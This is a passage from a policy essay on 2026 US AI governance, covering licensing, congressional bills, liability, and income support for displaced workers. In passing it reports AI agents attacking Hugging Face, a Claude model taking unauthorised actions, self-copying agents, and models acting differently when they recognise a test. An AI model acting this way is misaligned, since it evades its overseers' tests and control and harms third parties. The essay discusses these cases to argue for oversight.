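The United States has no comparable federal law, but for part of 2026 it had something close to licensing. A June executive order set up a voluntary framework that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and expressly stated that it did not create a licence. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that the system amounts to licensing in practice.

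These events show that a government can stop a model quickly. Outsiders can't judge whether it stopped the right models because they don't know what standard it applied. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

The voluntary accord of September, which Trump called "morally binding" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*), gives companies more say. In December the six signatories accepted deadlines. Each must form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 January each must set its own minimum internal standards for those controls, and aims to have held a board committee meeting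 to review compliance. The companies set no date for finishing the audits.

Advocates of regulation had already called such promises inadequate. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation joined groups as different as Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies in a letter asking the Senate for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to add stricter rules (ARI, 2026).

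### The aviation model

Anthropic's June 2026 proposal follows the example of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. Amodei argues that disclosure was the right policy while the risks were unclear, because a detailed law might have missed the real dangers. He argues that the risks are now clear enough for binding rules. The proposal would require testing of models above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the others worse.

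The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. The government could block a model, or reverse its release, if it posed an unacceptable risk in one of the four areas. Companies would also have to protect their models from theft and report incidents promptly.

The comparison with aviation works best for the principle that a company should not be the only judge of a product that can kill many people. It works less well for testing, because engineers understand why an aircraft flies and can calculate when a wing will break, but nobody can yet calculate when a model will fail to follow an instruction. Models are also harder to withdraw from use than aircraft. A company can switch off a model on its own servers, but it cannot recall one that thousands of people have downloaded.

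Aviation also shows the risk of a regulator delegating too much. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, which regulators grounded only after two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, had killed 346 people.

In October, someone leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had given to lawmakers. A company spokesperson said that the draft represented the June proposals, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Companies could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Evaluators who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it.

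The draft is weaker than the June essay suggested. Hashim (2026) points out in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that evaluators could certify themselves, and that the Commerce Department could never set standards for them or define a safe model. The department would have to persuade a federal court to block a model, and the court would not have to defer to the department's judgement or the evaluators'. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the judge would have to consider the harm from blocking a model but not the harm from leaving it on the market.

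The draft would also have overridden SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, all of which Anthropic had supported. Hashim says the draft has good provisions on security, containment failures and automated research. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the wording on state law was "not precise enough" and the company would revise it.

Heron shows how high the threshold is. Even after a break-in that cost $30 million, the government could not withdraw the model without showing that it might soon do more than 30 times as much damage, or hurt more than 50 people. There may be only small warnings before a loss of control causes a large disaster, and a rule that requires proof of an imminent disaster would stop officials from acting on them.

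### Three bills in Congress

Federal proposals became stricter during 2026. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. The draft drew opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

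The two sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. It combined disclosure and annual independent audits with emergency powers, and it overrode state law in only three areas, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill. In November, Trahan published a summary of her revised version, which leaves stronger state laws in place.

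Two other proposals followed within weeks. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, and Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy circulated a draft of the SAFE AI Act. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare the three proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

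| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| What the government can block | Dangerous models, though no binding federal safety standards apply | Any advanced model without approval for release | Models that look unacceptably dangerous, judged against government standards |
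| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |
| Status in early December 2026 | Summary published; not law | Introduced; not law | Discussion draft |

The SAFE AI Act is best suited to addressing loss of control because it requires testing before a company uses a model internally. Rules that apply only at release would not have covered the model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face. The Act would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, limit how fast capabilities grow and require human oversight of AI research. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect let the Center ban fully automated AI research. The Act would therefore permit some of the pacing that Amodei wants.

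The Act's main weakness is that most of its measures would start only 18 months after it passed, although the power to order an emergency halt would begin almost at once. If the Act passed in the middle of 2027, the other measures would start around the end of 2028. The government would need time to hire evaluators and write standards, but developers could release several generations of models in the meantime.

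None of the bills is close to passing. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that 11 AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September and none had reached the House floor. Bills that have not passed lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors would have to introduce them again. Democrats will then control Congress, which improves the bills' prospects, but Duball reported in September that Trump still opposed federal legislation. Congress needs two thirds of both chambers to override a veto, and only one of the three bills, the SAFE AI Act, has formal support from both parties, with a single Republican backer.

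### Whether regulators know enough

Amodei's essay sets out the classic objection, associated with the economist Friedrich Hayek, that regulators often lack the information they need to judge complicated trade-offs well. A related difficulty is the *Collingridge dilemma*, in which a technology's effects are hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily. A law written early enough to stop a danger may therefore fail to cover it.

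The objection has some force. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, reviews a regulatory blueprint that OpenAI published in June. It finds that the blueprint's most important requirements, including evaluations of severe risks and outside audits, depend on methods that do not yet exist. A law can set a date for an audit, but without an agreed standard, the auditor may check only whether the company followed its own plan.

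Andrew Freedman of Fathom, who supports independent testing, argues in a statement on the July bill, published by Capitol Releases, that lawmakers should not try to write perfect rules and then leave them unchanged. He wants private verifiers that compete with each other and are held accountable for real-world results. Competition could encourage better tests, but Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects auditors to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Bullock's worry is more convincing when the company chooses the auditor, because a company that wants a quick release has little reason to pick a strict one.

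Governments can also build their own knowledge. The UK AI Security Institute reported a Claude model's unauthorised actions in August, which shows that public employees can find dangerous behaviour in a frontier model. Regulators' lack of knowledge is a poor argument against disclosure, because disclosure would give them some of the knowledge they lack.

A harder problem is that a test may miss the danger no matter how competent the tester is, as Anthropic's own checks did before its break-ins. More tests help with rare faults like Heron's, but they don't help if a model behaves differently whenever it concludes that it is being tested.

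A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, which is a reason to keep checking it afterwards. Public Knowledge, a consumer group quoted in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”*, wants binding evaluation during development, before release and while a model is in wide use. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, supports independent monitors inside companies. They could read the records of a model's ordinary work, which the model is less likely to mistake for a test and which includes far more cases than any evaluator could set up. A licence should be easy to suspend, because the most important evidence may arrive after the government has granted it.

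### Compliance costs and regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when regulation is bent to serve the companies it is meant to restrain. This can happen, for example, when rules cost so much to follow that only large companies can afford them. According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, used the term for the plan Amodei published in November. The suspicion is not new in AI, and CSIS recalls that OpenAI called for licensing powerful models in 2023.

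Size thresholds can limit these requirements to large developers. The July version of the FRONTIER Act covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Training at that threshold takes about 70 million H100 chip-hours, which would cost about $140 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. That version required annual audits only for companies that had at least $50 million in revenue and had also spent $1 billion on AI development over three years.

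Costs could still favour the largest companies among those covered. If an audit costs $5 million a year, that equals 1.5 percent of AI development spending for a company that spends $333 million a year, but less than 0.02 percent for one that spends $30 billion. A delay may hurt more than the cost of the audit, because a company with a single product has nothing else to sell while it waits for approval. Smaller developers would therefore benefit from fixed deadlines for decisions and public funding for tests.

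Leading companies can also gain from rules that are too weak. Anthropic's October draft would have burdened its rivals very little but protected all developers, including Anthropic, from strict state laws and quick federal action. The charge of regulatory capture fits that draft better than the November plan, which would let officials block training and internal use.

Lawmakers can reduce the danger of biased evaluations by changing who chooses and pays the evaluators. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this in an experiment, published in 2013, on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally hired their own auditors, who often reported false readings just below the legal limit. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and checked some of their work. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to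 report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories cut their pollution. Evaluating an AI model is much harder than measuring smoke, but evaluators hired by a developer have the same incentives as auditors hired by a factory, and lawmakers can change those incentives without better tests.

### Discretion and political favouritism

A president with the power to block models could use it to punish companies, holding up a critic's product while approving a supporter's. Hinting at this might be enough to change what companies say in public. Amodei's June proposal therefore called for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Hashim reads the October draft as a company's attempt to protect itself after a capricious executive branch had targeted it.

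To prevent abuse, the draft required the government to go to court before blocking anything. This would restrain vindictive officials, but it would also delay legitimate action, and there may be no time for a trial if an AI agent is copying itself. The July version of the FRONTIER Act instead combined emergency orders with court review, so that the government could act within hours and a judge could lift an order that lacked evidence. Making orders expire after a few weeks unless the government publishes its reasons would limit abuse further.

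Even without a licensing law, officials have discretion over which models stay available. The administration made Anthropic withdraw two models for 19 days by using export controls that Congress had not designed for that purpose. Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act would in effect make the current approach official. If so, it could give companies more protection than they have now, provided that the final text includes published criteria and a right of appeal.

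### California's suit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face, alleging that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. Duball describes a separate class action that accuses the company of breaking California's law against computer intrusion.

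The suit shows that a state can act without waiting for Congress or for a new AI agency. OpenAI will find it hard to blame the agents, because a California law in force since January 2026 bars developers from arguing in their defense that an AI system acted autonomously. The state still has to prove its case, and a court is more likely to hold a company responsible for a danger it had reason to expect. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI staff had raised security concerns months before the attack and that the company did not act on them. If that is accurate, it would help the state considerably.

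Litigation can also uncover facts. A court can make OpenAI's executives answer questions under oath and order the company to hand over documents on matters the outside investigation did not cover, such as how training produced the behaviour.

But the suit came four months after the attack and could take years. OpenAI can release many new models in that time unless a judge orders otherwise. Damages normally depend on the harm that occurred, not on how much worse it might have been. If the attack cost its victims little, even full compensation may cost OpenAI less than the safeguards that would prevent a disaster.

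Congress could strengthen liability law. The SAFE AI Act would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, apparently without requiring victims to prove that the developer was careless. A House Democrat has also drafted a bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Mandatory insurance would help cover damage beyond what a company can pay, though no insurer could cover a worldwide catastrophe. Insurers would also have their own reasons to inspect the company's safety work.

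Greater liability could make companies more secretive. OpenAI published an account of the attack and let investigators read its records, and both may now help the people suing it. Another company in the same position might say nothing. Mandatory incident reporting would make that silence illegal. American aviation law goes further and keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports out of lawsuits for damages, so airlines and manufacturers have less to fear from helping investigators. Victims can still sue, but they have to prove their case with other evidence.

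## Income support, help for displaced workers and public shares in AI wealth

Some politicians and AI companies want to respond to public concern about AI with better unemployment benefits, cash payments or a public share in AI companies. These measures would not make an AI agent easier to switch off. In June 2026, alongside Amodei's essay, Anthropic proposed separate frameworks for the two problems, one for testing and blocking dangerous models and another for protecting workers.

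Money makes more sense as a response to people's fear of losing control of their own lives. Someone with six months' income saved can turn down a bad job or join a strike more easily than someone a week from missing the rent. An independent income may also preserve some of people's bargaining power if employers and governments come to need their work less, as Kulveit and colleagues expect.

AI companies have their own reason to support a safety net. Amodei sees public hostility to data centres as largely an outlet for wider economic anxieties, so relieving those anxieties could make the centres easier to build. A generous safety net might therefore speed up AI development that other people want to slow. This doesn't weaken the case for helping displaced workers, but it is a reason not to count that help as an AI safety measure.

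### The economists' statement and the jobs data

*We Must Act Now*, the statement that Acemoglu signed in July 2026, is four sentences long. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham organised it, and 16 Nobel laureates were among the first to sign, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) reported that nearly 2,000 people had signed within days, from Paul Krugman on the left to Niall Ferguson and Tyler Cowen on the right.

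The statement warns of "large-scale job displacement" but also mentions possible major gains in living standards, according to ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026). It calls for economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the economics of transformative AI and to build institutions that steer AI towards complementing people. AI complements nurses, for example, if it makes their work more valuable rather than reducing the number of nurses hospitals need.

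The four sentences specify no tax, benefit, law, cost or deadline, and do not mention AI systems escaping control. This probably helps explain how Krugman and Cowen could both sign. The University of Virginia's business school, where Korinek is a professor, describes the statement as one contribution to an "unsettled debate" (UVA Darden, 2026).

Signing also did not require anyone to predict job losses. A month earlier, the Wall Street Journal had surveyed 16 leading economists. Eight expected AI to cause no net change in jobs, five expected net losses and three expected net growth, according to a Platformer article excerpted in beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Sixteen people are too few to represent the profession, but their answers show that not all prominent economists are alarmed about AI and jobs.

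AI could cause a great deal of hardship even if it creates as many jobs as it destroys. For example, a 55-year-old bookkeeper who loses a job in Ohio may not be able to become an electrician in Texas. Senator Mark Kelly's 2025 plan mentioned a possible 12 million job transitions by 2030 (Office of Senator Mark Kelly's *Kelly Releases AI for America*).

Employment data from 2026 are mixed. In *No Widespread Displacement* (August 2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. The Banque de France reported in October that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations, but found no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. Youth hiring there also fell in jobs with little exposure to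 AI, which suggests that something else was at least partly responsible.

R Street Institute's *Licensing the future* (Nicholas Thielman and Justin Callais, 2026) adds that researchers still dispute the American findings on entry-level jobs, and that in some professions exposure to AI is associated with higher output and employment. Its conclusion that AI has not so far caused mass job displacement seems right, but today's figures are weak evidence about later years. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages rise until shortly before they collapse, so the labour market could look healthy even if a collapse were coming.

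### Six ways to help one worker

Suppose AI threatens the job of a bookkeeper who earns $50,000 a year. Each of the main proposals would help in a different way and depends on a different assumption.

| Policy | What it would do for the bookkeeper | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Pay for a course in another occupation | Employers in that occupation are hiring |
| Wage insurance | Pay half of the lost wages, or $7,000 a year, after a move to a $36,000 job | The bookkeeper can find another job |
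| Retention incentive | Give the employer a tax credit for moving the bookkeeper to a new role | The employer has other useful work |
| Job guarantee | Offer a public job, for example in child care | Government can organise enough useful work |
| Universal basic income | Pay a regular sum whether or not the bookkeeper works | Taxpayers can afford it |
| Public ownership | Pay a share of the returns from AI companies | The companies stay valuable |

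The first three policies help people stay in work or return to it, so they suit an economy in which AI changes jobs but workers are still needed. A job guarantee could replace missing private jobs, at least for a time. Basic income and public ownership could continue even if people's work were worth very little, but they are the hardest to pay for or set up.

### Trials of retraining

CBS News reports that many of the recent bills in Congress focus on training (*As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net*, 2026). Government training has a mixed record. In the late 1980s, researchers randomly chose which of about 20,000 applicants could enter programmes under the Job Training Partnership Act. Adults who got a place later earned modestly more than those who did not, but young people gained nothing. This makes it less likely that ordinary training will help the young workers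 whom AI may be affecting first.

A later trial of the programmes that replaced these compared job seekers who could get career counselling and money for training, those who could get only counselling, and those who received basic services such as job listings. Counselling raised earnings, but the training money added little over the next two and a half years.

Training for specific jobs that employers need to fill has done better. Katz, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?*, reviewed randomised trials of such programmes for low-wage workers. Participants' earnings rose by a little over a tenth to about a third, largely because they moved into better-paid industries. But these programmes screened applicants for ability and motivation, so they might work less well if they were open to everyone who loses a job in a sudden shock. Some also trained people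 for IT jobs, where qualifications may now lose value faster.

### Trials of wage insurance and job guarantees

Unemployment benefit normally stops when a person takes a full-time job. Wage insurance starts at that point, which gives people a reason to accept a lower-paid job quickly instead of waiting for one that matches their old salary.

The United States has offered wage insurance to some workers aged 50 and over who lost their jobs because of foreign trade. The programme paid half of the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years, with a cap of $10,000. *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman et al., 2024) compared people who lost their jobs shortly before turning 50 with those who lost them shortly after. The two groups should be very similar except that only the older one qualified. Those who qualified returned to work sooner. *Economic Policy Framework*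 (Anthropic, 2026) notes that lower spending on unemployment benefit and higher income tax revenue covered the programme's cost.

Other countries' results are less encouraging. A randomised trial in Canada in the 1990s offered displaced workers 75 percent of their lost earnings for up to two years if they found a new full-time job within 26 weeks. The offer had only a small effect on employment and did not reduce spending on unemployment benefit. In addition, the American study covered people near 50, who may respond differently from a 25-year-old with few savings and no previous salary to insure.

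There is less evidence on job guarantees. In 2020, the Austrian town of Gramatneusiedl began offering a paid job to every resident who had been unemployed for about a year. The economists Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner randomly chose who could start first, and also compared the town with similar places. Participants became better off financially and felt more secure, and long-term unemployment in the town almost disappeared. However, only a few dozen people took part in the randomised comparison, and finding useful work for ten million people would be a very different task.

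The closest American proposal is the AI Tax and Work Protection Act, which Representative Greg Casar introduced in August 2026. It would tax tokens, the small chunks of text that AI models process, and use the money for jobs in house building, infrastructure, child care and elder care. The tax rate would rise with unemployment so that the programme could grow when more people needed work (Office of Representative Greg Casar). The bill would fund jobs through grants but does not appear to promise one to everyone who asks. Senator Elizabeth Warren has argued for using AI taxes to help pay for a jobs guarantee, FinanceBuzz reports.

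Companies cannot avoid a token tax by reporting a loss. But the tax would fall equally on a school that uses AI to tutor children and a bank that uses it to replace clerks, and developers could reduce it by making models that need fewer tokens for the same job. A rate that depends on unemployment would also rise in a recession unrelated to AI.

### Paying employers to keep workers

Retention incentives are meant to prevent job losses rather than help workers after they lose their jobs. They might slow automation enough for people to retrain or retire, but much of the money can go to employers for keeping workers they would have kept anyway.

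Suppose a company with 1,000 workers plans to dismiss 50, but a tax credit of $5,000 for each worker it keeps leads it to dismiss only 30. The government pays for 970 workers to save 20 jobs, which comes to $242,500 per job. If the credit covers only workers whom the company moves to a substantially different role, and there are 100 of these, saving the same 20 jobs costs $25,000 each.

Anthropic proposes the second kind of credit. It accepts that such schemes can keep unproductive companies going and attract fraud. The US credit for employers who kept staff during the pandemic drew so many doubtful claims that the IRS stopped processing new ones in September 2023. A company could also give an old job a new title and call it a "new role", which officials would find hard to check.

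### The cost of $1,000 a month

A universal basic income avoids most of these administrative problems because nobody has to prove why a person lost a job, but it would be expensive. Paying $1,000 a month to each of the roughly 270 million adults in the United States would cost $3.24 trillion a year. That is 62 percent of federal revenue in the 2025 fiscal year, which was about $5.2 trillion, and about twice the cost of Social Security, the public pension and disability programme.

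This gross cost overstates how much the programme would change people's incomes, because many would pay some of the money back in tax. Suppose that adults have an average income of $60,000 and that a 20 percent tax on all income funds a $12,000 payment to each of them. Someone with an income of $30,000 pays $6,000 in extra tax and so gains $6,000 overall. At $60,000, the tax and the payment cancel out. Someone with an income of $150,000 pays $30,000 and loses $18,000 overall. The net cost falls on people with above-average incomes, but everyone's tax rate rises by 20 percentage points, which makes extra work less rewarding.

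Replacing existing benefits with a basic income would reduce the extra tax needed, but it could leave some people worse off. A disabled person who lost $1,500 a month in benefits and gained $1,000 would have $500 a month less to live on. Keeping existing benefits alongside a basic income would be safer for the poorest people, but everyone else would pay more tax.

### What happened when people received cash

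In the largest American trial of payments this size, OpenResearch, with some funding from Sam Altman, gave $1,000 a month to 1,000 randomly chosen low-income adults in Texas and Illinois from 2020 to 2023. A comparison group of 2,000 people received $50 a month. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) found in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* that recipients worked about 1.3 hours less a week than the comparison group and were two percentage points less likely to be in the labour force. Their yearly income, excluding the payments, was about $1,500 lower.

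Most recipients kept working, and even after their earnings fell, they were about $10,000 a year better off. But the payments did not lead to clearly better jobs, which should disappoint supporters who expect cash to transform people's careers. Early improvements in stress and mental health also faded after the first year.

Finland paid €560 a month to 2,000 unemployed people for two years from January 2017. Unlike ordinary unemployment benefit, the payment continued if they found a job. Recipients were more satisfied with their lives than a comparison group, and in the second year they worked about six more days. The government had changed the benefit rules for other unemployed people by then, so the payment may not have caused the whole difference.

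Alaska has paid nearly all its residents a share of the returns from its oil wealth since 1982. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared the state with a weighted combination of similar states and found no effect of the payments on the share of people employed, although part-time work became more common. The payments are permanent, but the 2025 payment was $1,000, equal to only one month of the Texas and Illinois payments.

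These results weaken the objection that people will stop working if the government gives them money, but they cannot show what would happen if most people had no work to return to. Participants in the temporary trials also knew that the payments would end, and their taxes did not rise by 20 percentage points to fund them. If AI did take over most work, a small reduction in working hours would matter much less than whether the payments were large enough and would last.

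### Taxing an economy with fewer wages

Income support may become harder to finance just when people need it most. According to *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), about three quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from taxes on labour. The United States taxes income from capital, such as profits and dividends, more lightly. Revenue could therefore fall if AI shifted income from labour to capital, even if the economy grew.

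Suppose an economy has $100 of income, of which workers receive $60 and owners of capital receive $40. If the government taxes wages at 25 percent and capital income at 12.5 percent, it raises $20, three quarters of it from labour. Suppose AI then makes the economy 20 percent larger but cuts workers' share of income to 30 percent.

| | Wages | Capital income | Tax on wages | Tax on capital | Total tax |
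|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $60 | $40 | $15 | $5 | $20 |
| After | $36 | $84 | $9 | $10.50 | $19.50 |

The country is richer, but revenue falls slightly and many more people need help. If the government taxed both kinds of income at 25 percent, revenue in the second row would be $30. Higher taxes on capital might discourage some investment, but in this example they could raise a lot of money without a special tax on AI.

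Ramzanali notes that the AI developers OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI currently pay no federal corporate income tax because they do not make a profit. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, which supply and distribute AI, are profitable but received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. Ramzanali lists 34 possible taxes, including taxes on data centres and layoffs. A tax on chips or data centres could raise money sooner than a tax on AI developers' profits, but a profits tax would raise more if AI became as lucrative as investors hope.

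### Kelly's AI Horizon Fund

Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, introduced the Make AI Work for Americans Act on 24 September 2026. It would create a trust fund, the AI Horizon Fund, paid for by three taxes on the largest technology companies. The taxes would apply to digital advertising revenue, to AI use, measured by the data it generates, and to the "excess profits" of AI companies. Congress would provide an initial $30 billion, which the fund would repay over time, according to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026).

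The fund would raise unemployment benefits to at least 75 percent of previous wages for 26 weeks. It would also pay for service jobs that lead to careers in human-centred work, and for programmes that help people start small businesses. Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three Democratic presidents, argues that the service jobs could give young workers experience that AI now makes harder to get (Office of Senator Mark Kelly's *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act*, 2026). That part of the bill fits the 2026 employment data fairly well, which show the clearest signs of trouble among people starting their careers.

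Under the bill, someone who earned $1,000 a week and would now receive $400 a week in benefits would get $750, or $9,100 more over 26 weeks. If the fund spent its first $30 billion on nothing else, it could pay that increase to about 3.3 million people. At 10 percent unemployment, about 17 million Americans would be out of work, so the taxes would have to raise much more to pay it to all of them.

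Kelly's office did not give Roll Call an estimate of how much the taxes would raise. The excess profits tax may bring in little from AI developers that make losses. The advertising tax would probably be more reliable, but advertising revenue is not closely related to how many people AI puts out of work. The bill had no co-sponsors when Kelly introduced it, although unions and several prominent economists, including Acemoglu and Brynjolfsson, supported it.

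Thielman and Callais object that the bill would leave in place a barrier that government created, occupational licensing. About 22 percent of American workers need a licence to do their jobs. Licensed workers are 24 percent less likely than others to change occupation, and workers whose licences apply in only one state move between states 36 percent less often. Kelly's bill would help people pay licence fees but would not make licences easier to obtain or transfer. The R Street Institute argues that this would reinforce the barriers.

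The bill does have this gap, and Anthropic also recommends licensing reform, though it wants a much larger role for government than R Street does. A nurse who moves from Ohio to Arizona should not need to qualify again. But the mobility figures may overstate the effect of licences, since people who spend years qualifying for a profession have good reasons to stay in it. Licensing rules can also protect jobs from AI by requiring a qualified person to approve a decision. Even if a job no longer requires a licence, an unemployed bookkeeper still needs money for rent while training for it.

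### Anthropic's three levels of unemployment

Anthropic ties its proposals to the unemployment rate, because it cannot predict how severe job losses will be:

- *About 5 percent.* The government would introduce wage insurance, retention credits, training grants and licensing reform. It would also extend investment accounts, which it now opens for some children at birth, towards everyone of working age, starting with young adults and workers in exposed occupations.
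- *About 10 percent.* Unemployment benefits would last longer automatically, and people who had used them up would receive monthly payments for basic needs. Anthropic would also support rules that slow the pace at which companies replace workers, as long as they applied to every company.
- *Above historical peaks.* The government would have to replace income for a large share of the workforce and find new taxes to pay for it. Anthropic lists basic income and sovereign wealth funds as possibilities but does not yet recommend either.

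At the first level the headline figures would look normal, but Anthropic recommends starting those measures now because they would be useful in almost any future. There is also a good case for automatic benefit extensions, since Congress had to pass emergency extensions in past crises. Studies that Anthropic cites found that longer benefits during the Great Recession and the pandemic did little to discourage people from looking for work. CBS News reported that Senator Ron Wyden introduced a similar measure in October, which would double the duration of benefits to 52 weeks if unemployment jumped.

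But the unemployment rate can understate job losses because it counts only people who are looking for work. Suppose 95 people have jobs and five are looking for one, so unemployment is 5 percent. If five more lose their jobs and keep looking, the rate doubles to 10 percent. If those five stop looking, it rises only to 5.3 percent, because five people are now unemployed in a labour force of 95. Anthropic therefore wants governments to watch wages, labour force participation and labour's share of income as well, but it does not specify what levels should trigger more help.

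The investment accounts would do little for anyone who loses a job soon. A deposit of $1,000 that grows by 7 percent a year is worth about $1,225 after three years and $3,380 after 18. Anthropic accepts that the accounts are slow and therefore argues for starting early. It also warns that some measures suited to a temporary shock could make matters worse if demand for labour fell permanently, because they tie income more closely to having a job.

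Anthropic says it is willing to help pay for these policies. It has pledged $200 million for research on economic policies and $150 million for a fellowship programme. The $350 million total is welcome, but it is about 1 percent of the initial sum in Kelly's bill, and the framework does not commit Anthropic to any particular tax. A company that expects to cause some of the disruption should not be the main judge of its severity, which is an argument for the independent government unit that Anthropic proposes to track AI's effects.

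### Sanders's 50 percent stake

Sanders would give the public a stake in AI companies instead of a share of the taxes. His bill of 18 June 2026, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would require companies with at least $200 million in annual AI revenue to make a one-time transfer of half their shares to a sovereign wealth fund. Companies that also do other business would have to separate it from their AI business, so that the public owned part of the AI business only. A summary of the bill puts the fund's initial value at $7 trillion.

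The fund would pay out 5 percent of its value each year, or $350 billion. If the government spent all of it on direct payments, each person in the country would get a little over $1,000 a year, about a twelfth of what a $1,000 monthly income would provide. To pay for the monthly income at the same 5 percent rate, the fund would need about $65 trillion, more than nine times its estimated starting value.

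Ownership has one advantage over many fixed benefits. If AI replaces workers on a huge scale, AI companies will probably become much more valuable, so the fund will grow when people most need it. If AI disappoints, the payments will shrink but fewer people will have lost their jobs. People who receive the payments would also bear losses if the companies' value fell, although the summary suggests that only the companies would. The government would have paid nothing for the shares, but a 50 percent fall would cut the payment from $1,000 to $500.

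The yearly payments could also undermine public control. Many fast-growing companies pay little or nothing in dividends, so the fund might have to sell shares to raise the 5 percent. If it sold 5 percent of its holding each year, its stake would fall from 50 percent to 47.5 percent after one year and about 30 percent after ten. With half the votes, the fund could block any decision that needed a majority, but after the first sale the private shareholders could outvote it if they voted together.

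Sanders wants the fund to have shareholder votes as well as money. The president would nominate seven commissioners from a list provided by Congress, and they would use the votes to block decisions that harmed the public. One commissioner would have to be an expert in AI safety, and no more than four could belong to the same party. Unlike the other economic proposals, the fund might stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. But shareholders rarely vote on individual releases or training runs, so the commission would need unusual access to the company to act in time.

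It would also have conflicting duties, because the commissioners would have to promote public safety, workers' welfare and financial solvency, among other goals. Sanders says the public must be able to slow AI down (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*), but a vote to delay a profitable model could reduce the next payment to every voter. The R Street Institute's objection that restricting AI shrinks the revenue available to share therefore applies within this bill, as well as between the bill and the superintelligence ban. If restrictions cut AI companies' value by half, each person's payment would fall by half too. The public might accept smaller payments if it considered the restrictions necessary, but the payments would give it a reason to oppose restrictions.

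Investors' more immediate objection is that an owner whose company grew past $200 million in AI revenue would lose half the company. Some companies would therefore stay below the limit or split up, and investors would pay less for shares in new ones. Critics quoted in The Center Square expect companies to move abroad. The bill has rules against moving a headquarters to avoid the tax, but they could not stop founders from starting new companies in other countries. Owners would probably also challenge the transfer in court as a seizure of property without compensation.

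A smaller stake would reduce these problems. Fortune (2026) reported that Trump had also proposed a government stake in AI companies, without stating its size or purpose. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favoured a sovereign wealth fund, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent preferred to put shares into the children's investment accounts. OpenAI has proposed a public wealth fund too. Sanders's summary cites Anthropic as another supporter, but the list of ideas it refers to did not necessarily represent Anthropic's position.

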